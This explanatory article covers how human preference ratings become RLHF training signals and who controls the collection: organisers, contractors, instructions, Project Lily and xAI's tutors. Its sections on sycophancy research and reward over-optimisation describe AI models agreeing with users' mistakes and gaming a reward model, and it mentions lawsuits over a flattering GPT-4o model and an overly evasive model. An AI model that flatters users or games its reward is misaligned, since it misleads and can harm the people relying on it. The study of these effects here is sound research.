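# Power and control in human feedback collection for AI training

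## How does a human rating become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of which outputs are better. A person compares two answers from a language model and picks one. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between clips of gameplay to train programs to play Atari games, and researchers soon applied the method to summarising text. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT and said it had trained the model using RLHF.

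Most raters who make these comparisons for the leading models are paid workers, whom companies also call annotators, labellers or tutors. The organisers are the laboratory staff, contracting firms or research teams who run the collection. They choose the raters, the questions and the answers to be compared, write the instructions, check the work and decide how to handle disagreements between raters. Any of these choices can change what the finished model does, and because of the arithmetic of training, even a slight influence on the ratings can matter a good deal.

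OpenAI's InstructGPT, a retrained version of its GPT-3 model, set the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked rival outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings as preference data for the reward model. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers, with no rater involved. This small group of contractors had a large effect. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. According to the paper, the model now followed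 the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

### From a choice to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Output A sympathises, suggests one quick practice run and tells the user to rest. Output B tells them they'll be fine and should stop overthinking it. A rater sees both and picks A.

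Some interfaces also let the rater say how much better A is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Organisers usually reduce this rating to a plain win or loss before training, so the data contains only a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, also warns that pairwise comparison in general is simple but may hide how strongly the rater felt.

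The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number, r. To connect these numbers with choices, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

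Under this logistic function, two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring output a chance of about 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no fixed zero above which an output counts as good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may well be wrong, if the rejected one was worse.

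Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. A vote for A raises A's score relative to B's, noticeably if the model had scored the two equally but only slightly if it had already scored A far higher. A vote for B shifts the scores in the opposite direction.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A. The average penalty is smallest when the reward model predicts a 70% chance that a rater prefers A, so the model still reflects the split among raters. Solving the formula for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

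### From a score to a changed model

The last step does something different with the number. Engineers have the language model produce outputs, score them, and adjust the model to raise the expected score. They also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a reward model is only reliable on text of roughly the kind it has seen. The objective is:

maximise (average reward) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

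KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The organisers choose the weight β. The larger it is, the closer the new model stays to the old one and the less it can change to increase reward.

This objective has an exact solution. With some algebra, which Lambert sets out in full, one can rewrite it as a divergence between the new model and one particular distribution, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical. In that distribution, the probability of each output is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(reward/β). For two outputs this gives:

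new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If the starting model was equally likely to produce either answer to the panicking user, the old odds are 1. With a gap of 0.85 and β = 0.1, the new odds are (0.7/0.3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. Although three in ten raters preferred the blunt answer, the fully optimised model would give it about twice in 10,000 replies.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general rule that the best policy under this objective raises the raters' preference shares to the power 1/β. It gives typical values of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the power is typically between 10 and 100. The table shows a few cases for β = 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give each answer.

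| Raters preferring A | Reward gap | Odds of A over B after training | Share of A among the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | about 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | about 1,050,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |

Shifts in rater support affect the model's answers most when raters are almost evenly split. If support for A rises from 45% to 55%, A's share of the model's answers rises from 12% to 88%. On such a question, an organiser could reverse the model's usual answer by adding a sentence to the instructions that changes the choice of one rater in ten.

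The starting model also matters, because its odds multiply the result. If the model had favoured B by 99 to 1, the same ratings would leave A ahead by only about 48 to 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the limiting case, in which an output that the starting model gives zero probability stays at zero however many raters want it.

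Amplification can be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in a widely used Anthropic dataset, and that much of this is probably random error. Overweighting the majority reduces that noise, much as a majority vote would, but it also removes the minority view when raters hold different values, because the objective treats both cases the same way. Engineers can adjust the degree of amplification. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, which makes it possible to keep the model near its starting point without sharpening the preferences as much. One setting recovers the raters' own proportions, weighted by the probabilities the starting model already assigned.

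The 4,800 to 1 figure is a limit that assumes a perfectly fitted reward model and a language model trained to the optimum. In real systems, preference data are sparse, so the reward model has to infer the split on one question from choices on similar ones, and training stops before the optimum. The transfer from reward model to language model can also go wrong. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) found that reward models trained on human choices could reproduce fairly closely how raters weighed competing principles, but that language models trained against those reward models might not.

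The direction of the effect has better support than its size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the tendency to agree with mistaken users. They took factual questions, added a cue such as a wrong answer that the user half believes, and generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Next, they had a language model draft several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, which is a simple way of optimising against a reward model. Increasing the number of drafts led to more agreement with the error on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and more correction on the rest.

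In their theory, such a lean depends on the average log-odds of raters' preferences. Raters can therefore favour agreeing replies in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction, if their few preferences for correction are much stronger. The effect also shrinks towards zero when the starting model already gives the correct facts such high probability that it hardly ever agrees with the mistake. The experiment used public reward models and replies written for the purpose, so the 30 to 40% figure is not an estimate for commercial systems.

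Training a language model against a reward model amplifies quirks in the preference data along with the preferences. In an Anthropic experiment that Lambert describes, researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other, because the language model was fitting quirks of one half of the data. Lambert regards this over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF, and the KL penalty as a way to limit it.

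Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, adjusts the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. It optimises the same objective with the same penalty, so the rule that Slocum and colleagues proved also applies to it.

### Human ratings beside other rewards in 2026

In 2022 human ratings were the only workable source of reward for this kind of training, but they are now one of several. For mathematics and code, laboratories increasingly use automatically checkable rewards, where a program tests whether the answer is right or the code runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mainly in this way, then added a final round that mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. For tasks without a checkable answer, laboratories can have an AI model score each output against a rubric, a list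 of criteria for that prompt. AI models can also make the pairwise choices in place of human raters.

Cost explains much of the shift away from human ratings. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but carry systematic biases into the model. Academic studies find that AI-made preference data perform about as well as human data. The large laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and how much of each kind they use is not public. Human ratings now make up a smaller share of the training than before and are concentrated on matters such as tone, helpfulness and safety, where no program can check the answer.

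### Who decides what

The rater's click is one of several decisions people make between the user's panicked message and the changed model. The table shows who usually makes each one when a laboratory buys ratings from a contracting firm.

| Decision | What it settles | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which situations the ratings cover | Laboratory, often with texts from users or raters |
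| Outputs shown | Which alternatives a rater can choose between | Laboratory |
| Instructions | What counts as better | Laboratory, in agreement with the contracting firm |
| Recruitment | Whose judgements count at all | Contracting firm, to the laboratory's requirements |
| Checking | Which ratings pass as competent | Reviewers at the firm, and laboratory staff |
| Discarding of data | Which ratings reach the training run | Laboratory |
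| Aggregation | How several judgements become one signal | Laboratory |
| Penalty weight β | How far the model follows the scores | Laboratory |
| The comparison itself | Which of two outputs wins | Rater |

The evidence for this generalisation is thin. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with both its human preference data and a full account of how the developer collected them. Arrangements also vary. OpenAI, for example, screened the InstructGPT contractors itself.

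The choice of prompts is a routine decision that can matter a lot. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly used prompts that customers had typed into its test interface. It took at most 200 from any one user and left out customers who had built the model into their own products. For the first version, it asked the raters to write prompts. It is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this arrangement makes a model more sycophantic, because a rater who shares the mistake in a prompt will tend to reward the answer that repeats it. Separating the roles would make it hard for raters to hold live conversations with a model, because someone else would have to pick the replies.

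The laboratory chooses which outputs to have rated mainly on technical grounds. Ratings work best on text from the model in training or a closely related one, so engineers use a recent version to generate the candidates. Raters can choose only among those candidates. If both replies to a panicking user are cheerful and useless, a vote for the better one still teaches the model to be cheerful.

After signing a contract, the laboratory and the firm supplying the ratings negotiate a long instruction document that covers priorities and awkward cases. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The early batches help calibrate the work, and the laboratory can expect to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. It hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of ratings probably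 never reach a final model. Discarding ratings is a form of power, because whoever decides which early ratings were poor also decides what later ones should look like.

Laboratories repeat these steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in production, they keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. Meta collected ratings for its Llama 2 model in 14 rounds. A laboratory that dislikes how one round of ratings changed the model can revise the prompts or instructions before the next, but raters see one comparison at a time and cannot make similar adjustments.

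Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom that principles leave a rater to decide which output is better. Their example is a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One reply sends the user to a doctor, another lists alarming diagnoses, and a third offers reassurance. Accuracy, referral to experts and calming the patient are all reasonable aims, but they favour different replies. Unless the instructions rank these aims, the rater has to, and the data record only which reply the rater chose.

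## Whose judgement is a rater asked to give?

A rater choosing a reply for the panicking user could be judging which reply the company would want, which would calm someone down, which most people would like to receive, or which a chatbot should be allowed to give. The same rater might choose a different reply for each of these questions.

Steve Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that organisers rarely make clear which kind of question they are asking. One of the three roles he distinguishes is extension, in which raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. Raters in this role should try to answer as the designers would, and designers who disagree with an answer have no reason to defer to it.

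Raters in the evidence role tell the designers something new, so the designers would be irrational to ignore an unwelcome answer. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or public opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive.

Raters with authority settle the matter because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single paid rater lacks this authority, but he thinks a group could gain it if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the organisers agreed to let them decide.

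Each role calls for a different way of running the collection. The table sets out what follows from Coyne's account.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about public opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | A random, representative sample |
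| Wording | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, is this true?" | "Would most people find this offensive?" | "Should the system be able to produce this?" |
| Checking | Gold-standard labels and inter-rater agreement | Inter-rater agreement | Neither | Neither |
| Aggregation | Majority answer | Usually the majority answer | Share of raters on each side | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

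The last row applies when several raters have judged the same item. If raters are trying to reproduce the designers' single view, a 70–30 split is mostly error, and the designers can use the majority answer. If the aim is to measure public opinion, the split itself is the result to report. Under authority, a minority that loses every vote may have a fair claim to extra weight, and Coyne leaves that question to moral argument.

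Gold-standard labels, the answers that organisers fix in advance to check raters, suit extension. The designers' answer is correct by definition, so a rater who often gives a different one is doing the job badly, and removing that rater improves the data. Under authority, the same test would let designers remove the representatives who disagree with them. High inter-rater agreement is also the wrong target under authority, because a representative sample of a divided public ought to disagree.

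### OpenAI's contractors

InstructGPT is the clearest example of extension, but Coyne finds the same approach in two earlier projects. In 2019, researchers gave raters about 100 comparisons they had made themselves as examples, and in 2020 another team defined a good summary "according to our judgments".

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm. It assessed candidates on four things:

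- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of several outputs
- how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about

The rough cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The researchers made the final choice by judgement. They asked about cultural groups because they wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content in many areas, and they could not legally hire by demographic group.

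After hiring the contractors, the researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions, revised the instructions as the project went on, and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly to make this close contact possible. They also told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations.

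Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, besides the contractors' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". In the preprint, but not the conference version, they added that this meant aligning "by proxy" to OpenAI as a whole.

OpenAI also tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the 40 contractors. It hired a second group through the same two suppliers, without the screening test, and used none of their ratings for training. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. They agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, compared with 72.6% for the original contractors. The researchers also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's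 choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training.

These results are good evidence that the model had not overfitted to individual contractors, but weak evidence about the wider public. The second group came from the same labour market, and the five-way split included only people who had passed the screening. The main comparison was also easy. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and GPT-3 often failed even to attempt the task in the prompt, which people with very different values can agree is bad. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and said more work was needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so their data could seldom show where people disagreed.

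### Anthropic's crowdworkers

A month after OpenAI's paper appeared, Anthropic described a very different policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit".

Anthropic recruited US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and hired freelancers from Upwork. At first, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept working with those who wrote well and on varied subjects, guessing that they would also judge the replies well. They did not select workers by how closely their ratings matched the researchers' own. When the researchers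 later compared the two sets of ratings on about 320 examples, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Coyne classes this as evidence because Anthropic chose people who seemed able to think about complex questions and then relied on their judgement. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

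In practice, the crowdworkers had a good deal of guidance. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful. Its longer instructions included sample replies with verdicts, and the verdict on a reply that invented an air fare was "Never reward such behavior!" Researchers wrote daily to about 30 chosen workers on Slack to give guidance and discuss hard cases. In one message they suggested that workers treat factual inaccuracy as harmful.

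Anthropic's light checking was partly a matter of convenience, as well as of respect for the crowdworkers' judgement. Bai and colleagues had a practical objection to gold-standard labels, which they found hard to use with open-ended conversations and models that kept changing. They tried having crowdworkers review one another's conversations, but workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because the choice between replies was harder. Bai and colleagues expected to find better checks later.

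In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic's researchers still used human ratings for helpfulness, but replaced crowdworkers with an AI model that judged harmlessness using written principles. Coyne regards choosing the principles as extension, because they are specific enough to reflect some of the designers' preferences. A later variant, Collective Constitutional AI, let an outside group choose the principles.

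### When the roles conflict

Coyne describes three failures that come from mixing the roles carelessly. One, which he calls self-defeat, occurs when parts of a process work against each other, as when organisers recruit people to reflect community standards and then drop those who disagree with the designers. He finds mild cases at both companies. Anthropic diluted its crowdworkers' independent judgement with its own by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. OpenAI wanted contractors to reproduce its researchers' judgement, but it also chose them for their ability to notice things about particular groups, and that ability is a reason to learn from them.

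Coyne's criticism of OpenAI seems too strong. He allows extension and evidence to combine when the designers want to get the facts right or to follow the community's view. Researchers who want their model to avoid insulting Filipino users, and who know they would miss some insults, have good reason to hire people who would catch them. The real conflict is between two parts of the screening, because OpenAI also marked candidates on whether they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive. A candidate who noticed an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

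Fragmentation occurs when vague instructions leave raters to guess their role. Some answer on behalf of the company, some on behalf of the public and some for themselves, and the reward model learns from a mixture of their answers. Coyne gives the example of OpenAI asking contractors to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". He suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

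OpenAI left raters less room for interpretation than this example implies. The sentence comes from its instructions for the final evaluations, which also define each word with examples and explain how to weigh them against each other. For borderline cases, though, OpenAI told contractors to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which allows the rater's own taste to influence the judgement. When OpenAI surveyed its contractors, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 11 of them strongly. They could still have interpreted the instructions differently from one another. Coyne does not measure fragmentation, and he calls for interviews with raters and for studies of how instructions change their approach.

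Misattribution is a mismatch between what a company tells the public about its ratings and how it collects them. A company might present its raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public, but keep its power to overrule them and its gold-standard tests. If the model then caused harm, the raters would seem to share the blame, although the designers had kept control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting the phrase "agency laundering" from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. The InstructGPT paper does not do this, because its researchers acknowledged their own influence and declined to describe the result as alignment with "human values".

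### A role for each quality

Coyne's remedy is to split the rating into separate qualities and give raters the role that suits each. Tone can follow the company's own preference. For a question about medication, organisers should ask people who know the facts, and for offensiveness they should measure community standards. Coyne reserves the role of authority for questions such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. He cites jury learning, in which the person building a system specifies which groups' judgements should decide, as an existing method close to authority.

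Broad labels would need splitting too. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. He cites research in which rating each aspect separately worked better than giving one overall rating. Running several feedback collections would cost more.

A harder problem is that all these ratings have to shape one model, so someone must decide how much each quality counts. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness ratings separately, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. By changing the balance between the two kinds of ratings, they could train a model that was extremely evasive on sensitive subjects or one that almost always engaged.

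Coyne replies that any single reward already involves such a weighting, and that designers can also ask whether the weighting itself calls for extension, evidence or authority. This reply is consistent, but it leaves open who should make the final decision. A representative panel rating political answers would have little effect if the laboratory gave its ratings a tiny weight.

### Is control a fault if the company declares it?

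A laboratory might announce that its raters apply company policy, test their answers against its own and overrule them when they differ. If its instructions are clear, it can do all this without any of Coyne's three failures occurring.

Coyne offers two arguments for leaving decisions with the company. The first is that the company owns the product and has a reputation, and perhaps a right to free expression, at stake in how its model talks to users. He thinks this counts fairly strongly on style and helpfulness, and somewhat on other matters. The second is that if raters supply evidence or exercise authority, the company has a reason not to interfere with their answers, which shifts part of the responsibility for the results to them. People harmed by the model could then find that nobody answers for it, and it would be strange to blame a freelancer with so little control over the result.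 The company is the obvious party to hold responsible, so it can reasonably ask to make the decisions it will have to answer for.

A company can be responsible for a product without setting every standard it must meet. Carmakers, for example, are responsible for faulty brakes but don't set the speed limit. There is little reason for anyone else to intervene in a company's choice of tone for its chatbot. On political questions, however, Coyne argues that extension leaves the decision to an arbitrary few and risks elitism and paternalism. Disclosing the arrangement is honest and lets users who dislike it go elsewhere, but it gives no say to people who are affected by the product without having chosen it.

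A declaration also needs enough detail for outsiders to check it. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They found that current disclosure about RLHF has too little detail to evaluate deployed systems meaningfully from a range of viewpoints. To verify even a frank claim of extension, an outsider would need to see the instructions, the gold-standard answers and the rules for dropping raters.

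It is hard to give representatives authority when the organisers still create the panel, choose its questions and pay its members. Coyne answers that governments also set up agencies, then let them decide independently or even supervise the government. The comparison holds only if the laboratory also lets the panel decide independently. Law can protect an agency from the government that created it, but a laboratory can usually end a rater's contract or discard a batch of ratings without telling anyone. For raters to have authority in Coyne's sense, the laboratory would have to make a binding commitment that it could not quietly undo.

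## How far do rules and supervision decide what raters reward?

A laboratory that wants raters to apply its policy has to pass it on to people who often work for another firm and may never speak to anyone at the laboratory. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), one of the closest studies of how this happens, describes several weeks of fieldwork at two firms that label images for other companies' AI systems, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The researchers watched the work, sometimes took part in it, and interviewed labellers and managers. They also interviewed managers at larger labelling firms and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images, conducting 24 interviews in total.

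The Buenos Aires firm employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at the minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia firm had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. It paid the freelancers by the picture or by the label.

In one project at a Sofia firm, a client wanted workers to sort the faces in family snapshots for a phone's facial recognition system. The client emailed instructions to mark each face as male or female, assign it an age band, and choose one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no Arab or Persian option, although almost everyone at the firm came from the Middle East. When the interviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a picture whether a person was over 65, the worker in charge zoomed in on the skin around the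 eyes and said everything was clear. He added that nobody on the team had asked him anything about this project. The firm's founder said that they would ask the client when in doubt, and that "we usually obey everything that they say".

A project in Buenos Aires gave workers much more freedom. A prospective client sent film of a petrol station and left the team to decide what kinds of vehicle to count. The team found this uncomfortable and was unsure whether SUVs were cars or whether an ambulance needed its own category. The firm's quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value. One reviewer recalled an earlier job on which she had been sure of her labels until the client said they were all wrong, and she concluded that she had been mistaken.

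Miceli and her co-authors explain this with Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that then seem natural. Workers mostly found the categories self-evident, and they assumed that managers and clients knew better. Even when workers saw a clash with their own values, they still thought "the one who is paying" had the right to decide. The researchers do not accuse the clients of bad intentions. Several interviewees said that clients would not pay for extra checks on bias, and workers on tight deadlines often wanted clearer orders.

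The two firms were among the most willing to admit researchers, who chose firms with a clear hierarchy because they expected power to be easier to trace there. In Sofia, the founder proposed the interviewees, many of whom spoke limited English. People who depend on a firm for their income may also tell a visitor that the work is easy. Unlike identifying a car door, choosing the better reply for a user panicking about a presentation has no factual answer, so chatbot raters might resist a client's view more often. But the petrol station project suggests the opposite, because the workers there thought hardest about the client's wishes when the client had told them least.

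### The means of control

Written instructions can change the question a rater answers. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a newspaper account of a woman who worked on Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic. She saw a prompt and two replies, chose the reply that best fitted the guidelines, and rated it for violations. She was not asked which reply she would have liked to receive. Her task is an example of what Coyne calls extension.

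Worked examples help where a written rule is hard to apply. For a Spanish client, the Sofia team had to outline damage in photographs of cars, and two careful people could disagree about where a dent ended. The client sent step-by-step instructions with sample pictures. When workers' outlines still differed, the project manager called them into the office to go through the pictures together. The founder called the aim "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

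In Buenos Aires, a labeller with a hard case asked a reviewer, and the question could then go up to the team leader, the quality analyst and finally the client. Miceli and colleagues found that passing questions upwards was more common than discussion among the labellers. OpenAI's chat room for its InstructGPT contractors worked similarly, with fewer steps. In both, someone with more authority settles the hard case, and the answer can serve as a rule for the next one.

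Reviewers confirm or correct the finished work, and managers above them may check it again. Managers at the labelling firms defined quality in similar terms, as doing what the client expects. So many layers of review make it hard to tell later who decided on a particular label, and the firms kept no record of who made each decision or why.

Pay also puts pressure on raters. Workers paid per picture earn more by working faster, and on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace Anthropic used, a client can reject a finished task and pay nothing for it. Rejections also lower the approval score that other clients use to filter workers. A worker who is unsure what the client wants therefore has a reason to guess cautiously.

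Confidentiality limits what raters know and whom they can tell. In Sofia, only the founder had even a rough idea of what the car photographs were for. The client would not let the researchers publish its labels because it regarded them as a strategic advantage. Raters who work for AI companies often sign agreements not to discuss their instructions in public, so they cannot easily compare different laboratories' guides. A firm that is dissatisfied with a rater can also take them off the project.

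### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes a current example of this system at OpenAI. It draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and real prompts, and on an interview with someone who worked with the prompts. OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for the project to read real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

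A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about that user. The contractor then writes down what they believe the user is asking for, and rates and criticises a set of replies. According to one guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of the same investigation, reports that contractors rate replies from one to seven and also steer the model away from emojis and "AI-speak".

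Two of the project's aims are to make ChatGPT less flattering and to stop it from describing itself as if it were a person. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the model may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Suppose a contractor gets the message from the user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. A reply that claims to know the feeling should lose points, even if the contractor finds it the kindest. A reply that calls the situation stressful and suggests a practice run should do well. The contractor still decides how much warmth is appropriate.

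Writing the summary first probably also matters, because it commits the contractor to one reading of the request before they see which reply is most pleasant, and it gives a reviewer something to check. Unlike a bare choice between two replies, the written criticism also records some of the reasons for a score.

A rule against flattery may also correct a bias in the ratings. Shapira and colleagues found a bias towards agreement in public reward models. If raters' taste is part of the cause, a company that let its raters judge freely would train more of this bias into its model. OpenAI has a strong reason to avoid this, since several lawsuits allege that its flattering GPT-4o model contributed to users' suicides.

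The evidence for the project's existence and aims is good, because Cox saw the documents and OpenAI confirmed that it filters personal details out of conversations before contractors read them. Some other details come only from one contractor, who told 404 Media that the work paid over $50 an hour and was "very rote", and that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other. The contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise check facts, so Tom's Hardware infers that other teams do. The reports give no figures for how much the guides changed contractors' scores or ChatGPT's replies.

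### xAI's tutors

Elon Musk's company xAI employs hundreds of its own raters, whom it calls AI tutors, to train its chatbot Grok, while most of its competitors rely on contracting firms. In 2025, Business Insider obtained documents that xAI used to train new tutors. According to CBS News, the documents told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". They also said that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that "confirms or denies a user's bias", or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, also citing Business Insider, adds that reviewers had orders to challenge replies on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

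xAI then gave its tutors tests and laid off about 500 people, Business Insider reported in September 2025. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story from June 2026, says that many of those laid off that autumn were generalists. The company then looked for specialists, including accountants, scientists and comedians. It made more cuts in early March 2026 and later paused the hiring of specialists, partly because its personnel department could not keep up. The team's head, Diego Pasini, had recently finished secondary school and had been at xAI for a year and a half. He now reported to an executive from Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. The heads of the medicine, law and science group and the finance group had left.

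The wording of the instructions comes from documents, but the account of the staff changes comes largely from anonymous sources, and xAI did not answer Bloomberg's questions. These reports do not show that xAI dismissed anyone for disagreeing with its political instructions. They also do not measure how the instructions affected Grok, whose answers also depend on its other training data and on the standing instructions xAI gives the finished model.

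Every laboratory's guide encodes values, not only xAI's, whose critics have focused on the word "woke". CBS News describes writing detailed manuals of preferred ethical stances as a normal part of training, whether people or AI models apply them. OpenAI's guide includes a view on how a machine should speak to a lonely person, and the company's earlier instruction to put helpfulness above truthfulness in InstructGPT's training data was also a choice of values. xAI's instructions differ because they tell tutors to look for one side of a live political dispute. A tutor told to watch for one kind of bias will probably find more of it than of the opposite kind, even if both are equally common.

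"Woke ideology" is also vague, so individual tutors or their reviewers must largely decide what it covers. The other two rules can conflict. Suppose a user holds a false belief about immigration and crime. A reply that corrects the user denies the user's bias, while one that gives both views equal weight claims that both sides have merit. Unless xAI has ranked the two rules, the tutor has to decide which one to follow.

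### What the rules leave open

Buyl and colleagues, whose paper on "alignment discretion" provided the example of the tired user, worked out a way to measure how often raters face such decisions. They take a list of principles, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm", and ask of each one which of two replies follows it better. The answer for each principle is one reply, the other, or neither. Every pair of replies then falls into one of three groups:

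- consensus, if at least one principle favours a reply and no principle favours the other
- conflict, if at least two principles favour opposite replies
- indifference, if no principle favours either

They illustrate conflict with a choice between "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". The first may be more helpful, while the second follows the principle of referring people to experts. A rater has real discretion here, because either choice follows a principle. Under indifference the rater can choose freely, but no principle explains the choice. Under consensus the principles have already settled the matter, and a rater who chooses the other reply counts as arbitrary:

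arbitrariness = P(rater's choice goes against the consensus | consensus exists and rater has a preference)

For conflicts, the measure is principle supremacy. The supremacy of principle c over principle d is the share of cases in which the rater sides with c when c and d favour opposite replies:

supremacy of c over d = P(rater agrees with c | c and d conflict and rater has a preference)

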